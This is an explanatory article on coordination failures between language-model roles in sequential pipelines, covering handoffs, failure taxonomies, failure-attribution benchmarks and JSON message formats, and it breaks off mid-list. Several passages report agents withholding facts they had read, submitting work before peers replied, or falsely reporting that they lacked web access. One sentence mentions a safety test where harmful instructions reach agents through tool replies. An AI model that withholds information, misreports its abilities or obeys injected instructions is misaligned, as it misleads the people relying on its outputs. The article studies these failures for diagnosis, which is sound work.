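# Coordination failures between language-model roles in sequential pipelines

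## What is a pipeline of language-model roles, and where can it break?

A language model is a program that continues a piece of text, called the prompt. Many applications call a model several times for a single task, with different instructions each time. For example, one call might make a plan, another search for documents, another summarize the results, and the last write the answer. A *role* is one language model, or one copy of a shared model, with its own prompt and its own job in a larger workflow. In a *sequential pipeline*, roles run in order and each works mainly from the output of earlier ones. Earlier roles are *upstream* and later ones are *downstream*.

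A *handoff* is the point where one role's output becomes another role's input, and the *message* is the text passed between them. The message stands in for the *intermediate state*, which is everything the pipeline has established so far that later roles need, including facts, open questions and searches that found nothing. A message can be fluent and accurate but still carry only part of this state. Coordination failures are errors that arise at handoffs, often between roles whose outputs look sensible when read separately.

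### How a pipeline runs

An ordinary program connects the roles. For each role, a developer writes a prompt template, a text with named gaps such as `{question}` and `{passages}`. The program fills the gaps, sends the prompt to the model and gets text back. It then parses that text, extracting the parts the next step needs, such as the value of a field in JSON (a common notation for labelled data) or the words between two tags. It inserts those parts into the next template and calls the model again.

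The new call starts with an empty context, meaning the model has no text to work from until the program supplies it. The downstream role receives the upstream role's search results, reasoning and failed attempts only if the program copies them across, even when the same model plays both roles.

At every handoff, the developer decides what form the message takes and how much it includes. A *schema* can fix the form by specifying the fields and types that a message must contain. Output that breaks the structure the next step requires is a *format violation*. Deciding how much to include takes more judgement. In the question-answering system from *GRASP* (Jenkins, Korlakai Vinayak and Hu, 2026), a planner splits a question into sub-questions and a separate role works on each. The program passes only the original question and the earlier sub-questions with their answers from one of these roles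 to the next, and discards the passages, search calls and reasoning. This keeps every context short, but it also means that a wrong early answer arrives without the evidence that might have shown it was wrong.

### Where the design came from

Before language models, crowdsourcing projects split large jobs into small tasks for many workers, and they had long struggled with early mistakes that spoiled later stages. *AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2021) applied this practice to language models. It defined chaining as breaking a task into steps, each a separate run of a model, with the output of one step used as input to the next. Models at the time did badly on tasks with several reasoning steps or several goals at once, and Wu, Terry and Cai expected them to do better on narrower steps. One of their chains rewrote blunt feedback on a presentation in three steps, which split the criticism into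 separate problems, proposed fixes for each problem, and composed a friendly paragraph. In a study with 20 people, participants got better results with chains about 82% of the time.

Those participants could read and edit everything that passed between steps, though. Most later pipelines run with nobody at the joins.

Problems between steps appeared early. For *PromptChainer*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) spent three months with two software engineers and three designers who were building chains, and recorded the difficulties they had. Models returned text in arbitrary formats that the next step could not use. A small edit to one prompt could turn short phrases into a numbered list and break every later step. A poor output from one step could also affect the steps that followed.

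Some systems introduced in 2023 gave the steps job titles. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) simulates a software company in which a product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a tester work in sequence. Because free text could degrade as it passes between roles, as in the game of telephone, each role has a schema for its output, and the roles exchange documents and diagrams. *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is less rigid. Pairs of roles discuss each subtask of design, coding and testing until they agree, and only the agreed solution goes forward, partly because the models of the time could not hold the whole conversation and partly to keep each role's attention on its own task.

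These systems are meant to provide specialised roles, smaller contexts and a chance to check work between steps. How useful those checks are depends heavily on the kind of work. MetaGPT's engineer role runs tests on its code and gets up to three retries, so it has a fair chance of catching a bad program before passing it on, but a summary can't be tested by running it.

### One question, three broken handoffs

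In this invented example, a user asks, "In which city did the designer of the Tarrow Lighthouse study?" This is a *multi-hop question*, one that requires combining facts from several documents in steps. According to passage 2 in the collection, Ines Varga designed the lighthouse, which opened in 1904. According to passage 5, Varga studied in Graz, moved to Cork in 1898 and built eleven harbour works on the Irish coast.

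Three roles handle the question. The searcher queries a search engine as often as it needs to, then returns a field listing the passages worth reading, such as `{"passages": "2, 5"}`. The program looks up those passages and puts them in the summariser's prompt with the question. The summariser writes at most forty words. The answerer receives only the question and the summary. When all goes well, the summary reads "Ines Varga designed the Tarrow Lighthouse. Varga studied in Graz", and the answerer writes "Graz".

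Suppose instead that the searcher finds both passages and writes, "The second and fifth passages look most useful." A human colleague could use that reply, but the parser looks for a field named `passages` and finds none. Depending on how the developer wrote the program, it then halts or gives the summariser an empty string, so the pipeline fails even though the search succeeded. Halting is better because the developer learns where to look.

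Now suppose the format is correct and the summariser writes: "The Tarrow Lighthouse opened in 1904. Its designer, Ines Varga, moved to Cork in 1898 and built eleven harbour works on the Irish coast." Every word is true, but the summariser has dropped the *answer-bearing information*, the facts needed to work out the final answer, even though it had the passage in its prompt. The answerer will quite likely answer "Cork", because that is the only city the summary mentions.

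The searcher can also stop too early. Suppose it looks up the lighthouse and returns only passage 2. The summariser writes, "Ines Varga designed the Tarrow Lighthouse, which opened in 1904." This is a fine summary of passage 2, but it passes on the first hop as if the work were complete. A better message would have added that Varga's place of study was still unknown and that the next search should be for Varga. Without this, the answerer has to guess or rely on what the model learned in training.

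Whether the summary omitted the fact or the search was unfinished, the answerer receives a fluent text that doesn't mention the place of study. The first problem requires a better summary of the passages already retrieved, and the second requires another search. A developer who sees only the final answer cannot tell which repair is needed.

Real systems come close to this toy example. The system in *Beyond Monolithic Architectures* (2026) has search, summary, update and answer roles, and the answer role writes once, after the search has ended. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) studied chains of planner, executor and critic because errors in them pass unnoticed from one stage to the next. Such breaks made up 41.8% of the failures of a planner-and-helpers design in *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering*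 (2026).

### Why separate prompts invite these failures

Developers have mostly trained language models to help a person who asks for something. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) point out that research on collaboration has also focused on this relation, and that it is unclear how much of the progress carries over to models working with each other. They tested 32 models on small mazes. Two copies of a model each saw a map with about half the cells hidden, and had to agree on every move. Nearly all the models did worse with a copy of themselves than alone, although half of them solved the full maze almost perfectly. OpenAI's o3 opened by fixing a notation for the map, asking for the missing cells and proposing next steps, while the weaker gpt-4.1-mini explained its symbols without settling on a notation. The partners in this experiment could reply to each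 other for up to 50 turns, whereas the answerer in the lighthouse example cannot ask the summariser anything.

Current models struggle to write for a reader who has not seen their work, even when that reader is the user. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*, collected 480 replies that eight models wrote to someone who had delegated research or business work to them. Another model, standing in for that person, judged whether each reply made sense given what the person had seen, and 54% failed. Most failed replies referred to material the person had never seen or used labels the model had made up during the work. The failure rate was 70% after three or more rounds of tool use and 48% after none.

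Those percentages describe messages to people, so they can't be read as rates for pipelines, but the mechanism probably carries over. A role that has just worked through a long context has short names for everything in it, which its reader has not seen. A searcher makes the same mistake when it tells the answerer "passage 5 confirms it" and the answerer never received passage 5.

A role also gets no feedback on the errors it causes, unlike a person who leaves bad notes for the next shift and hears about it in the morning. The role's call ends when its text ends, so its context never includes the parser's error or the answerer's wrong guess, and its weights do not change without further training.

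Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, think the problem is more fundamental because models learn by predicting the next word in a single stream of text, and so have no lasting representation of roles, task boundaries or dependence on other agents. They add that different internal states can produce the same sentence, so a reader can never fully recover the writer's state, and the errors add up over successive messages. This is a position paper without experiments, and its conclusion that prompting cannot fundamentally fix the problem seems too strong. A downstream role does not need the writer's whole state; the answerer, for example, needed only the word "Graz".

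### What researchers measure with

Pipelines are often tested on question answering because short answers are easy to check. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) contains about 113,000 questions that crowd workers wrote from Wikipedia paragraphs. Many require the reader to identify an intermediate *bridge entity*. For example, to find the birth date of Radiohead's singer and songwriter, a reader must first work out that this is Thom Yorke. In one standard setting, the system gets the two paragraphs it needs mixed with eight distractors.

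Some of these questions have shortcuts, and Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) built *MuSiQue* to exclude them. It has about 25,000 questions of two to four hops, such as "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?", in which each hop needs the previous hop's answer. They reason that a model that gets each hop right with probability *p* gets through *k* hops with probability at most *p*<sup>*k*</sup>, which is 0.66 for *p* = 0.9 and four hops. If the model can guess the last hop without the others, with probability *r*, adding hops does not lower *r*. A sound question keeps *r* below *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. Where a shortcut exists, a pipeline can lose the first hop's answer at a handoff and still answer the question correctly. 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set with questions across pairs of Wikipedia articles, often appears beside these two. MuSiQue is generally considered the hardest of the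 three, according to *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* (2026).

A broken handoff can also go unnoticed when a model answers from memory. Jenkins and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the questions without any documents, and it answered 39.5% of the HotpotQA sample and 17.8% of the MuSiQue sample correctly. They write that HotpotQA is increasingly regarded as near-solved.

The usual score is *exact match*, which is 1 if the answer equals a reference answer after normalising the text, and 0 otherwise. The version in *SQuAD* (2016), an earlier reading-comprehension set, ignores punctuation and articles. Exact match is so strict that human answers on SQuAD scored only 77.0%, mostly because people included or left out inessential words. If the reference answer is "Graz", the answer "Graz, Austria" scores 0 on exact match but 0.67 on the companion score, F1, which gives partial credit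 for shared words.

Exact match also gives the same 0 to a wrong answer and to an admission that the evidence is missing, even though an admission such as "the summary does not say where Varga studied" would expose a bad handoff. *EchoSpec* (2026) trained the small open model Qwen2.5-7B on such a score. Within 100 steps, the model's abstention rate on questions whose evidence the researchers had deleted fell from 47% to between 3% and 14%.

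A pipeline's score means little without a *single-agent baseline*, in which one model does the same task and keeps the whole context. Barrak, for instance, ran each of three models alone on the test questions before combining them.

Several groups also train roles with *reinforcement learning*. The model makes several attempts, a scoring rule gives each one a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. An *outcome reward* depends only on whether the final answer is right, and is typically 1 or 0, as in *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026). In some designs, the reward also depends on the output's format. In *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), the reward is the answer's F1 score if the output has the required structure and 0 otherwise, even if the answer is right.

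When several roles share one reward for the final answer, the reward doesn't show which role's behaviour caused the result. Working that out is called *credit assignment*. All three broken runs of the lighthouse example would earn 0, and a shared reward would penalise the searcher that found both passages along with the summariser that lost Graz. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) raises this objection to giving a searcher and an answer-writer the same reward for the final answer.

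## How often do handoffs fail, and how is a failure traced to a role?

The most widely cited count of these failures is in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025). They collected more than 1,600 *traces*, records of what the roles did and wrote during a run, from seven frameworks for building multi-role systems, including MetaGPT and ChatDev. (Papers on this subject usually call a role an agent.) The runs covered coding, mathematics and general assistant tasks, and used GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama, all now old models. Between 41% and 86.7% of tasks failed, depending on the framework.

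Expert annotators reviewed 150 traces and sorted the failures into 14 modes, which the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) groups into three categories. *System design issues* include roles that break their instructions, repeat steps or fail to stop when they should. *Inter-agent misalignment* covers breakdowns between roles. *Task verification* covers runs that stop too early and checks that a role skips or gets wrong. The annotators' agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI judge then labelled the full collection, with a kappa of 0.77 against human labels.

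The shares below come from the final version of the paper. An earlier version, which covered a little over 200 tasks, had different ones.

| | Earlier version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| **System design issues** (earlier called specification issues) | 41.8% | 44.2% |
| Disobeying the task specification | 11.0% | 11.8% |
| **Inter-agent misalignment** | 36.9% | 32.3% |
| Information withholding | 1.7% | 0.85% |
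| Ignoring another agent's input | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| Mismatch between reasoning and action | 14.0% | 13.2% |
| **Task verification** | 21.3% | 23.5% |

The often-quoted 42% and 37% are the earlier shares of the first two categories. Most of the later fall in misalignment comes from one mode, failing to ask for clarification, which went from 11.7% to 6.8%. Writers still mix up the two versions. For example, tianpan.co's *why multi agent llm systems fail* (2025) attaches the old shares to the 1,642 traces of the final version. Each column adds up to 100%, so the figures are shares of all the failures the judge labelled, not the proportion of runs or handoffs that went wrong.

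### Which MAST modes concern handoffs?

*Information withholding* means that a role has information the others need and does not pass it on. In one of the traces, a supervisor told a phone role to log in with an email address. The phone role read in the documentation that the username had to be a phone number, but it didn't report this and tried the email address anyway. The summariser that drops Graz in the lighthouse example is another case.

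*Ignoring another agent's input* is also a failure to pass on information, but here the message contains the fact and the role that reads it does not use it. Withholding and ignoring together make up under 3% of the labelled failures, which probably understates how often information gets lost between roles. To label a fact as withheld, a judge has to compare a message with everything its writer had read, which is much harder than noticing that a role repeated a step.

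In a *mismatch between reasoning and action*, a role's action contradicts its own reasoning. A searcher might conclude that it still needs Varga's place of study and then return its list of passages without searching again. The handoff usually leaves out the reasoning, so the downstream role has no sign of the mismatch.

*Disobeying the task specification* covers any failure to meet a task's stated requirements. For example, ChatDev was asked to write a chess game that accepts moves in standard notation, but it wrote one that takes pairs of board coordinates. MAST has no mode for format violations, and this one is the nearest fit. A searcher disobeys its specification if it writes "The second and fifth passages look most useful" where its prompt demands a JSON field. But the 11.8% also includes roles that misread what the user wanted, so it is not a rate of format violations.

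The four modes add up to about 28% of labelled failures. I would treat that as a rough upper estimate for handoff failures in 2025 frameworks, since many of the cases in the two larger modes didn't involve a handoff.

### Taxonomies from 2026

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) classified 3,211 failed runs on tasks that included HotpotQA and MuSiQue. All of the runs were multi-round debates rather than chains, so the agents worked on the same question, read each other's answers and could revise their own. Failures to recover from or correct an error appeared in 94.9% of the failed runs, and failures in reaching a group decision appeared in 83.4%. A run can carry several labels, so the percentages sum to more than 100%.

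Most of this does not transfer to a pipeline. In the lighthouse example, no other agent corrects the answerer, so it cannot fail to take up a correction. A more useful comparison comes from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, where giving the agents a search tool cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%, while assigning explicit roles had no detectable effect.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting closer to a pipeline. The agents ran in separate containers and could communicate only by message. Each had private documents and worked for a different person or organisation. From more than 2,500 runs over 488 scenarios, the researchers derived 20 failure modes in four categories: finding and delegating to peers, keeping records consistent, verifying claims, and staying faithful to the instructions of whoever the agent works for. The models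 included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so these problems persisted in models newer than those MAST covers.

Several of the cases that Shekkizhar and colleagues collected look like bad handoffs. Lead agents often submitted their work before hearing back from the peers they had asked. One listed an expert report as "not provided" when a peer it had never contacted held the file. Another agent, whose browser tool was off, reported that it had no web access, although it could have fetched pages from the command line. Its peers believed it and stopped trying. In the whole collection, they found no agent that went back to a source to test a peer's factual claim. A pipeline that relies on the downstream role to notice bad messages therefore depends on checking that these agents did not do unprompted.

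Format problems are much more prominent in studies that start from bug reports. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) analysed 385 faults from the issue trackers of 40 software projects. Data schema mismatches, where a model's output or other data doesn't fit the structure the receiving code requires, were the largest root cause at 28.0%.

### Why the percentages do not compare

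How common a failure appears depends on what a study counts. In the lighthouse run, the summariser drops Graz, the answerer writes "Cork" and no role checks the answer. A judge using MAST might record information withholding and missing verification, each making up 50% of the labelled failures. If the judge counted runs instead, as the debate study does, each failure would appear in 100% of them. A study of bug reports would probably record neither, because no program crashed and no developer opened a ticket.

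The mix of cases also affects the result. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes a safety test in which harmful instructions reach an agent by different routes. Replies from outside services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but 84.6% of the labelled tasks placed the attack there. After adjustment, the odds of success by that route were 1.15 times those of the other, with an uncertainty interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data could not show a difference in either direction. Similarly, a collection with many chatty frameworks will yield many repeated steps, and a collection of strict JSON pipelines will yield many parsing errors.

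Handoffs have no general failure rate. A developer who wants the rate for a particular pipeline has to measure it by finding out which role was responsible for each failed run.

### What counts as the deciding step

Researchers call this *failure attribution*. The usual target is the *decisive error*, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. In the notation of *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), let *Z* = 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, and let τ̃<sup>(*i*)</sup> be the run that results from correcting step *i* and letting everything after it unfold again. The decisive step is then

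*i*\* = min { *i* : *Z*(τ̃<sup>(*i*)</sup>) = 0 }.

A failure is attributed to the earliest step whose correction would make the run succeed. The word "earliest" is necessary because correcting the last step always rescues a run. For example, replacing "Cork" with "Graz" in the final step makes the answer right. Without this condition, every failure would also be attributed to the answerer.

Failures also show up in the answerer's output, because that is what a user or scoring program sees. If the summariser dropped Graz, the answerer's "Cork" is a reasonable reading of a bad summary, and the decisive error is the summariser's. If the searcher stopped after passage 2, the error is the searcher's, and the summariser did nothing wrong. Rewriting the answerer's prompt will fix neither error.

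Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a different rule in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. They do not count an error as decisive while a later role still has the job of catching it. If one role invents a fact and a verifier two steps later lets it through, they blame the verifier. If the lighthouse pipeline had a verifier that missed the error, the summariser would be at fault under the previous rule and the verifier under this one. Both answers can be useful to a developer because they point to different repairs, but accuracies measured against the two kinds of label are not interchangeable.

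### Asking a model to find the culprit

The method that takes the least work is to give a language model the trace and ask which role failed and when. The 2025 Who&When benchmark made this a standard test. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems, with human labels for the responsible agent and step. The best results were 53.5% accuracy for the agent and 14.2% for the step. Naming the agent is easier because, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, a model can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent if that agent acts many times. For example, if a searcher runs five queries and the third is the mistake, a model that blames the fifth still names the right agent.

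Who&When contains what the agents wrote but not the inputs they received. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of its cases a developer could not reliably attribute the failure from that record. Missing inputs are an especially serious problem for handoffs, because a reader can't tell what a summary left out. For example, "Its designer, Ines Varga, moved to Cork in 1898" looks like a good summary to a reader who doesn't know that the summariser had also read where Varga studied.

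TraceElephant is a set of 220 failures with full inputs, prompts and settings, from three systems that the developer can run again. A model that could look through the whole trace identified the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs, the step score fell to about 19%, and without the settings as well, to about 17%. In all these tests, the model was given the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, which is normally unavailable in deployment, the full-trace scores fell to 59.1% for the agent and 26.1% for the step.

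Failures are harder to trace in long runs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failures in which the decisive error came a median of 48 steps before the end. The best of five existing methods found the exact step in 13.2% of them. The paper's own method, which organises the candidate steps and the explicit handoff instructions before reaching a verdict, found it in 24.1%.

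| Test | Failed runs | Right role | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, outputs only | 184 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| TraceElephant, full inputs (Chen and colleagues) | 220 | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant, with reruns | 220 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| LongRCA Bench (Zhang and colleagues) | 1,140 | 51.1% | 24.1% |

These tests use different models and failures, so the rows are not a ranking. In every test, though, a model that names one step as the cause of a failure is wrong at least two-thirds of the time. Its answer can give a developer a place to start reading, but its accuracy is far too low for automatic repairs.

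### Replacing one output and running again

When a wrong answer follows a bad summary, someone has to replace the summary and rerun the rest of the pipeline to find out whether a good one would have produced a right answer, because the transcript records only what happened with the bad one.

For the lighthouse question, a developer would paste "Ines Varga designed the Tarrow Lighthouse. Varga studied in Graz" into the answerer's prompt. If the answer is now "Graz", the answerer works when given the right message. This does not show that the summariser was at fault, because the corrected summary would also fix the run in which the searcher never found passage 5. The developer must check whether the summariser could have written the corrected summary from the text it received. If it could not, the developer next gives it both passages, lets it write its own summary, and sees whether that summary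 leads to the answer "Graz".

A single rerun can point to the wrong role because outputs vary by chance. Suppose the summariser, given identical passages, keeps Graz in six tries out of ten. If a developer rewords the searcher's output and the change has no effect, one rerun will still give the right answer 60% of the time, and the developer may wrongly conclude that the searcher was at fault. The remedy is to run both the original and the changed pipeline several times and compare their success rates. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) takes a similar approach. It resamples one step, runs the rest of the pipeline forward, and measures how far the distribution of outcomes shifts. So far it has been validated only on synthetic cases with a known cause. *REFLECT*, a related method for failures that raise no error message, patches a suspected step, reruns the pipeline, and uses any change in the outcome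 to revise its initial judgement about which step failed.

In TraceElephant, reruns raised step accuracy by only three percentage points. The method picks candidates by reading the trace and then tests them, so most mistakes made in the reading probably carry over.

Another approach is to create failures whose cause is known from the start. *Who&When Pro* has 12,326 of them, each made by replaying a successful run exactly up to some point and then injecting an error. *AgenTracer* also uses replay and injected faults, and a small model trained on its dataset beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on Who&When by up to 18.18%. Labels made this way are much more reliable than a reader's guess about where a run went wrong. But injected errors may not resemble the ones pipelines make on their own, and a subtly incomplete summary seems harder to fake than a wrong number.

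A run restored from a saved state can diverge from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 mid-run states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, restored each one, and compared what followed with the original run. Although the saved states were identical by checksum, the restored runs diverged from the original in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with each other, so comparing copies would have missed the problem. The snapshot had left out the position of the random number generator, and saving it removed every divergence. They found no such measurement reported for any of the rerunning methods they reviewed. A plain chain whose roles only read text is easier to rerun, since the messages are nearly all of its state, but a searcher that queries a live index has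 the same problem.

### Several errors in one run

Looking for a single decisive error works poorly when one error leads to others. For example, the searcher may break the format, after which the program passes on an empty string, the summariser invents a summary and the answerer repeats it. A developer would want to know about all of these errors and which ones led to the others.

Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE*, build a graph of which types of error tend to lead to which. For each pair of types A and B, they compute how often A comes first in the traces that contain both, and how much more common B is in traces with A than in traces without it. The weight of the arrow from A to B is the geometric mean of the two numbers:

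*w*(A, B) = √( Prec(A, B) × [ P(B | A) − P(B | not A) ] ).

If A precedes B in 90% of traces, and B occurs in 60% of traces with A and 20% of those without, the weight is √(0.9 × (0.6 − 0.2)) = 0.6.

These links between errors are still only correlations, so the paper tests the more promising ones. To see whether error A leads to a later error B, it has a model rewrite the step that contains A, then continues the run from there with every tool result held at its original value. AI judges check whether A is gone and whether B still appears. One link that held up runs from formatting errors to failures in handling context, as repairing the format made later losses of context less common. This suggests that some of what looks like forgetting late in a pipeline begins with a malformed message earlier in the run.

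A judge then uses the graph to read new traces. It lists the errors it can see, and a second call asks it to look for the types that usually follow them. Hou and colleagues tested this on TRAIL, a benchmark whose annotators marked every error in each trace. The main score was F1, which balances missed error types against false alarms. On TRAIL's general assistant tasks, F1 rose from 33.5 to 42.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 25.8 to 37.2 for the open model GPT-oss-120B, but fell from 37.1 to 30.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Adding the graph to a single prompt, without the second call, did worse in 14 of 15 comparisons.

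Locating the errors remains hard. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified both the type and the location correctly in only 15.3% of cases on the assistant tasks, and most models located fewer than 8% of errors correctly on the long software-repair traces. The graph helps a judge detect types of error more than it helps locate them. The reruns also hold tool results fixed, so they don't capture how a bad query in a search pipeline spreads errors by retrieving bad documents.

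### Judges, and runs that end well

AI judges produced most of the labels behind these numbers. In the debate study, GPT-5.4-nano did most of the labeling, and its labels matched those of human annotators fairly well on a sample of 200 runs, with an F1 of 0.91 for broad categories and 0.84 for fine ones. Results on MAST's categories are less reassuring. On the 393 traces that Hou and colleagues used, always answering that a failure mode is absent would be correct 69.5% of the time, because most modes are absent from most traces. That is higher than the accuracy of every model in their main comparison, with or without the graph.

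Human experts also sometimes disagree about which agent or step caused a failure. Before discussing the difficult cases, the experts who labelled TraceElephant reached a Krippendorff's alpha (read much like kappa) of 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step. Some of an attribution method's apparent errors will therefore be on runs where two careful readers would also disagree.

Attribution also starts from failed runs, so it leaves out runs that end in a correct answer. Pitre and colleagues had a judge label 500 successful debates without knowing how they had ended, and 91.2% contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed runs, at 35%. The two groups differed in whether the error persisted. Agents stuck to a wrong framing of the question in 8% of successful runs and 60% of failed ones.

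In a pipeline, an answerer similarly hides a damaged handoff when it fills in missing information from memory. Catching the summariser's error would require checking the summary itself, whether or not the final answer was right.

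## Why do roles break the required output format, and does enforcing it help?

A language model writes one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, the software picks one, and the model continues from the longer text. A role that must reply in JSON therefore has to work on the task and keep track of every open bracket and quotation mark in the same stream of text. The parser accepts the reply only if all of it fits the syntax. If a message has 50 places where a wrong token would break it, and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, only about 61% of messages will parse (0.99<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.61).

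*Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (Prajapati and Mohite, 2026) lists the usual faults of a small model: missing brackets, broken escaping, truncated text and added commentary. JSON puts text values between double quotation marks, so any double quotation mark inside the text needs a backslash before it, and a line break must be written as `\n`. A short summary rarely needs these escapes, but Python code needs them on almost every line, so a role that passes code inside a JSON field has many more chances to make an escaping error. Truncation happens when a reply reaches the length limit that the developer set, normally before the closing brace. Models probably add commentary because they were trained to help people, who like explanations.

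Some rejected replies contain a good answer. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports two common patterns in failed outputs from open models. Some replies gave a full worked explanation with the JSON object at the end. Others put a correct object inside a Markdown code fence, the rows of backticks that make a chat window display text as code. Many parsers strip the fence, but this experiment counted both patterns as failures because the prompt asked for the object alone.

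Failure rates vary widely between models. On a task that required joining the last letters of eight names, Nguyen and colleagues found that none of the replies from Llama3-8B and Gemma2-9B parsed, while all of those from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B did. For the newer and larger Qwen3.5-27B, 82.4% parsed. Jourlin (2026), in *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs*, gave six models the same 500 passages and asked for the relations between entities in JSON. Every reply from Mistral-Small and Phi-4 parsed, but GPT-OSS-20B's replies failed to parse on 33.2% of passages, Qwen-3 14B's on 80.8% and Gemma-4's on 98.0%. Gemma-4 was right on every passage where its reply parsed, so its score mostly measured whether it followed the format.

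A better prompt can improve results, though it is hard to say by how much. Gemma-4's F1 on the task rose from 0.04 to 0.70 in Jourlin's finished pipeline. Jourlin credits the prompt with all of the gain, but the pipeline also enforced the JSON schema and accepted synonyms as correct answers, and both would have raised the score.

### What happens to a message that does not parse

Suppose the summariser in the lighthouse pipeline must return an object with one field, and writes:

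`{"summary": "A plaque calls Ines Varga "the builder of Tarrow Light". Varga studied in Graz."}`

The parser takes the quotation mark before "the" as the end of the value. It then finds a word where only a comma or a closing brace is allowed, and raises an error. Many programs catch that error and pass on the raw text. The answerer's prompt then contains a line of broken JSON where the summary should be, which does little harm here because "Graz" is still in it. A smaller risk is that the answerer copies the JSON format and replies `{"answer": "Graz"}`, which scores 0 on exact match if the scoring program compares replies with the bare word.

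Now suppose the summariser runs into its length limit:

`{"summary": "Ines Varga designed the Tarrow Lighthouse and moved to Cork in 1898. Varga stu`

The parser raises the same kind of error, and the program again passes on the raw text. This time the text lacks the information needed for the answer, and the answerer will probably write "Cork". The developer then sees an ordinary wrong answer, whereas if the program had halted, they would have seen a message that stops in the middle of a word.

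The program can also ask the role to try again. If 30% of messages are malformed and each attempt is independent, one retry leaves 9% malformed, and in a chain of five roles the share of runs with no broken message rises from 17% to 62%. If 40% are malformed, it rises from 8% to 42%. These figures are optimistic because attempts are rarely independent. For example, a model that wraps every reply in a code fence will do it again. At *temperature* 0, where the model always picks the most probable token, an unchanged prompt should give much the same reply. A retry is more likely to work if the new prompt includes the parser's error message, and a length failure needs a higher limit or a shorter message. For habits like the code fence, changing the parser takes less compute than calling the model again.

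### Five roles, with JSON and with plain text

Prajapati and Mohite ran the clearest test of how much malformed messages harm a whole pipeline. Their system, Parishad, has five roles that run in sequence. A Refiner turns the user's request into a task specification, a Planner writes steps, a Worker produces a solution, a Checker reviews it, and a Judge writes the final answer. All five use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, compressed to run on a desktop computer. In one version, each role returns a JSON object, and the program passes on the raw text when parsing fails. In the other, the roles write numbered steps and labelled sections in plain text, with no parser between them.

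The researchers used two benchmarks. GSM8K consists of school-level word problems in mathematics, and HumanEval asks for short Python functions that must pass tests.

| Set-up | GSM8K | HumanEval | Tokens per GSM8K problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call, no pipeline | 75.0% | 96.3% | 295 |
| Five roles, JSON messages | 45.0% | 56.0% | 8,688 |
| Five roles, plain-text messages | 82.0% | 81.7% | 3,098 |

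Prajapati and Mohite conclude that message format matters more than architecture, and they advise against JSON between roles for models under about 10 billion parameters. They put the share of malformed JSON at 30–40%. If each of five messages fails independently at those rates, all five parse in 17% (0.7<sup>5</sup>) or 8% (0.6<sup>5</sup>) of runs.

The JSON pipeline still solved 45% of the GSM8K problems, although broken messages seem frequent enough to explain the collapse. Even if the estimated 17% of runs without a broken message all succeeded, at least a third of the other 83% must have ended in the right answer, since (45 − 17) / 83 is about 0.34. Either many broken messages do little harm, as in the plaque example, or the breaks cluster in certain problems and more runs were clean than estimated. The paper gives the malformed share in its discussion without a table, so readers can't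 check which explanation is right.

Several other things changed along with the format:

- **Sample size.** The JSON pipeline ran on 200 of the 500 GSM8K problems and on the first 50 of the 164 HumanEval problems, because it took over 15 minutes per coding problem. Chance alone would move those two scores by about 7 and 14 points either way. That is too little to account for gaps of 37 and 26 points.
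- **Wording.** The plain-text version needed new prompts for every role. How much a prompt can do is visible elsewhere in the same study, where a differently worded single call scored 85.4% on GSM8K against 75.0% for the standard one. That is also better than the plain-text pipeline.
- **Length.** The model could hold 4,096 tokens in one call, and the JSON runs used more than twice that per problem over five calls. The Judge reads the output of every earlier role, so its call is the likeliest to have run out of room. A full plain-text run fits inside one window on average.

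Syntax errors probably caused a good part of the 37-point gap, but this test cannot separate their effect from that of wordy messages and weaker prompts. Removing JSON also did not fix the coding results, where a single call beat the plain-text pipeline by almost 15 points.

Prajapati and Mohite did not try the obvious alternative to dropping JSON, which is to make malformed JSON impossible.

### How constrained decoding works

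*Constrained decoding* controls the step where the software picks a token. The developer supplies a schema, and a library compiles it into rules about what may follow any given beginning. For every token of the reply:

1. The model computes its usual probabilities.
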